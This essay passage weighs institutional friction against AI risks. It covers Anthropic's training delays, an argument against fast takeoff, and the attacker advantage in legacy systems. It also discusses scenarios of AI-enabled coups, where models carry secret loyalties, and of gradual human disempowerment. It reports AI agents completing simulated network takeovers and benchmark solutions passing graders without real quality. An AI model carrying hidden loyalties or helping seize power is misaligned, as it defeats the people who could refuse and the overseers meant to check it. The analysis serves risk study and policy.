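An AI laboratory can also slow its own work on purpose. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay that Dario Amodei published on 30 November, reports that Anthropic has postponed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. When a new model surpasses the best existing ones, the company also waits 14 days before letting it help develop later models, though it may do safety work immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. That could slow development a great deal. METR lists three unreleased Anthropic models that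 finished training between July and October, so with a 90-day wait, a model's successor might be finished before the model was allowed to help with research.

The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei's essay says a lot about making AI trustworthy but nothing about ensuring that the officials who would hold the off switch are trustworthy too. He also expects the biggest laboratories to write rules that keep out competitors. Anthropic's delay applies to no other company until there is a law.

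### Whether a superintelligence needs practice in the world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated research will not quickly produce a superintelligence even if nobody slows the laboratories down. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

1. AI systems get good at what they can practise.
2. For most work outside programming, there is plenty of text about the work but no record of the steps that succeed. Training on such text is like learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game.
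3. Learning more from each example does not help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations cannot fill the gap. An AI can't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar task is accurate, and some facts, such as which product people will prefer, do not exist until people choose.
5. So a laboratory that wants AI to be good at most things has to put it to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

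He thinks an AI that improved itself in isolation would keep getting better at tests without getting much better at what they are supposed to measure. He points out that on one popular programming benchmark, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

If he is right, slow institutions hold AI back much more than the Texas pause does, because a hospital or ministry that keeps AI out also denies it the experience it needs to become good at medicine or government. METR's findings don't settle the matter, because they rely on benchmark scores, which he distrusts.

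People who expect a faster take-off have several replies. In the forecast *AI 2027*, which Reed criticises, fully automated programming leads within about a year to AI that is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. An AI might also learn an unfamiliar job quickly after starting it, as people do. Reed doubts that a laboratory could develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But the laboratories' customers already bring them real problems from many industries, though they may not share all the data.

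The argument is also little reassurance about an AI that is superhuman at only a few things. Reed makes an exception for programming, because programs are already text and the laboratories use their own coding tools. Breaking into computers is largely a programming skill, so an AI could do it very well without knowing how to run a company or win an election. Reed calls his own claims "bombastic". They are a good reason to doubt that a newly trained AI would outwit every politician, but they hardly justify worrying less about computer security.

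### Why old systems favour attackers

An attacker needs only one way into an organisation, while the defenders have to protect every machine and keep them all running. Suppose an organisation has 500 machines, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of a hole that an attacker could use. The chance of at least one hole is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. If the defenders cut the chance for each machine to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one hole is still about 39 percent.

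Old systems make this worse because some no longer receive patches and nobody has a complete list of them. If ten forgotten machines each have an independent 20 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, an attacker has an 89 percent chance of finding a way in, even if every other machine is secure. An AI attacker can try all ten overnight, but the owner still has to test each patch and wait for a maintenance window.

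Most serious cyberattacks require further steps after the attacker breaks into a network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated company networks that an AI agent must complete a long series of steps to take over. In 2024, agents completed only the first few steps. By 2026, the strongest agents could complete the whole attack in some attempts.

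The simulated networks lack many of the usual defensive tools and have no staff to watch for intruders and respond, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Detection reverses the defenders' disadvantage. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has a 10 percent chance of alerting someone who stops it, the attack succeeds only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). The results therefore apply more to a small hospital with one overworked technician than to a bank with a security team on duty all night.

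So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that researchers disclose. A Times Leader editorial cites a report by Google's threat-intelligence team, which found that monthly disclosures roughly doubled in the first half of 2026 but that hackers had exploited only about 0.2 percent of the flaws. The editorial concludes that defenders have at least a temporary advantage. In SC Media, Seemant Sehgal, who runs BreachLock, a company that sells security testing, similarly warns against mistaking a rise in findings for a rise in risk. He argues that one discovery serves the whole industry, but that each organisation still has to do its own triage.

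This is good evidence that not every new flaw is an emergency, but weaker evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. Out of 100,000 flaws, 0.2 percent is 200, and one flaw in software that runs most websites could do more damage than thousands of obscure ones. The figure also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. The same editorial cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Attackers may also have been short of skilled people, and AI would relieve their shortage too.

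Age occasionally protects a system. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a nuclear command network until 2019, and nobody could reach that network over the internet. But few old systems are still so isolated. The software that agencies add to connect old programs with AI tools can give attackers a way in, and a rare programming language hinders attackers less once AI can read it.

### People who can refuse

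People trying to seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down about two and a half hours after he announced it.

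Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, and that loyalty would spread with the model into armies and ministries. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into the systems of anyone who resisted.

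Suppose an illegal order needs 100 officials, and each has a 95 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If 100 copies of one AI do the same jobs and all react the same way, the chance that they all obey is 95 percent, because there is only one decision.

Real officials don't decide independently, because they watch which side is winning, and about half of all coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. AI could also make a coup harder, since a model that reliably refuses illegal orders would refuse them in every office at once. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend building AI that follows the law and won't help with a coup, having outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

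The protection comes from people's power to refuse, and slowness adds little to it. For example, a lawyer who has to approve each request for tax records protects taxpayers even if she answers within the hour. Leaving the request unread for six weeks first would add no protection. An agency could therefore use AI to shorten its queues and still keep the approval steps that protect people, as long as those who can refuse have time to understand what they are approving.

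### Institutions that stop depending on people

People could also lose their influence without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because these systems need human participation to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. People can therefore influence them by striking, leaving or refusing to cooperate, as well as by voting and choosing what to buy.

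As AI replaces human workers, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to consider what they want. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies can ignore voters' complaints, at least between elections. The companies then have more money to influence the law and the media, which makes it harder for voters to change course. This can happen without any AI planning a takeover, through steps that are each legal and look like sensible savings.

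Oil-rich states are a partial comparison. Rulers who live on oil revenue have often given their citizens little say, though Norway stayed democratic because it had strong institutions before it found oil.

Procedures that require a person, such as jury trials and public hearings, might slow this loss of human influence if the person can change the result. A company director who signs hundreds of decisions without reading them isn't controlling them. These procedures may also fail when institutions compete, because a country that insists on human officials could fall behind one that doesn't.

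People might keep their influence without working. Retired people vote, own property and benefit from many governments' policies. AI that served citizens faithfully could also read every bill for them and warn them when an institution was drifting away from their interests. But retired people depend on laws that others enforce, and most of them have children or former colleagues whose work still matters. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible way for people to lose influence, but they don't measure how fast it would happen, and nobody has seen an economy that could do without human labour.

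### Four threats compared

Whether friction helps depends on what a threat needs from institutions.

| Threat | What it needs from institutions | What the defence needs | Effect of friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Almost nothing | Approval, testing and installation of patches by every owner | Delays mainly the defence |
| Biological attack | Materials and equipment from suppliers, some of which check their customers | Tests, treatments and vaccines, with approval and mass production | Checks on suppliers delay the harm, but after an outbreak starts friction delays only the defence |
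| Seizure of power | Cooperation from officials and soldiers, until AI can replace them | Courts, legislators and officials who act in time | Delays the harm while people can refuse |
| Rapid industrial expansion | Land, power, permits and suppliers | New laws, inspections and agreements between states | Delays the harm if the builder obeys the law or needs the grid |

The table includes industrial growth, which is not harmful in itself, because a state, company or AI whose factories doubled every year could soon build more weapons than all its rivals combined. Permit requirements would slow such growth, but a government that wanted the weapons could waive the requirements.

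Texas could stop the builders within a day because they needed grid approvals from the state. A slow review committee at a hospital only gives attackers more time to exploit its old server, because they don't need the hospital's permission.

Friction sometimes delays neither AI development nor safety work. Slow building permits, for example, don't delay AI research on computers a laboratory already owns, or most research on making AI safe. A law against dangerous AI has no effect on a group secretly running a stolen model unless someone finds the group.

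A single AI could combine several of these threats. It could break into computers to get money, then pay people who didn't know whom they were working for. A bank's checks on large payments would then delay the AI, even if nothing had delayed the break-in. Such checks are valuable because they work even when no one knows in advance what the money is for, but they fail if the AI has taken over the bank's own systems.

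### What keeping every barrier would cost

Keeping every slow procedure in place as a precaution against catastrophic AI would carry its own risk, because slow institutions already cause deaths. In 2014 the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general identified 40 patients who had died while on a waiting list at the department's Phoenix hospital system, although he could not establish that the waiting had caused the deaths.

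The COVID-19 pandemic showed that slow procedures weaken the response to a disaster. In February 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits, while federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. If an outbreak doubles every five days, a three-week delay means about 18 times as many cases, and an engineered disease could spread faster.

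Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Americans outside the trials could not get it until December. Much of that time went into trials and manufacturing, and skipping the trials would have risked giving millions of people a vaccine that didn't work. A government could shorten the delay in the next outbreak by building spare factories and agreeing on trial designs beforehand, without dropping any safety checks, but a slow government is likely to put off those preparations.

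Failing institutions can also weaken a protection against abuse of power. People who have waited years for a permit or a pension may support a leader who promises to get rid of the whole bureaucracy, including the officials who could stop such abuse by refusing to take part in it.

It makes more sense to judge each barrier by what it delays. A hospital could approve urgent security patches in advance, with a tested way to undo them, because waiting mostly helps attackers. Requiring several people to agree before anyone copies a powerful model delays a thief but takes honest staff only a few minutes. Anthropic tries to make this distinction by exempting safety work from its waiting period. Somebody still has to decide what counts as safety work, and a method that makes a model easier to control can also make it more useful for building the next one.
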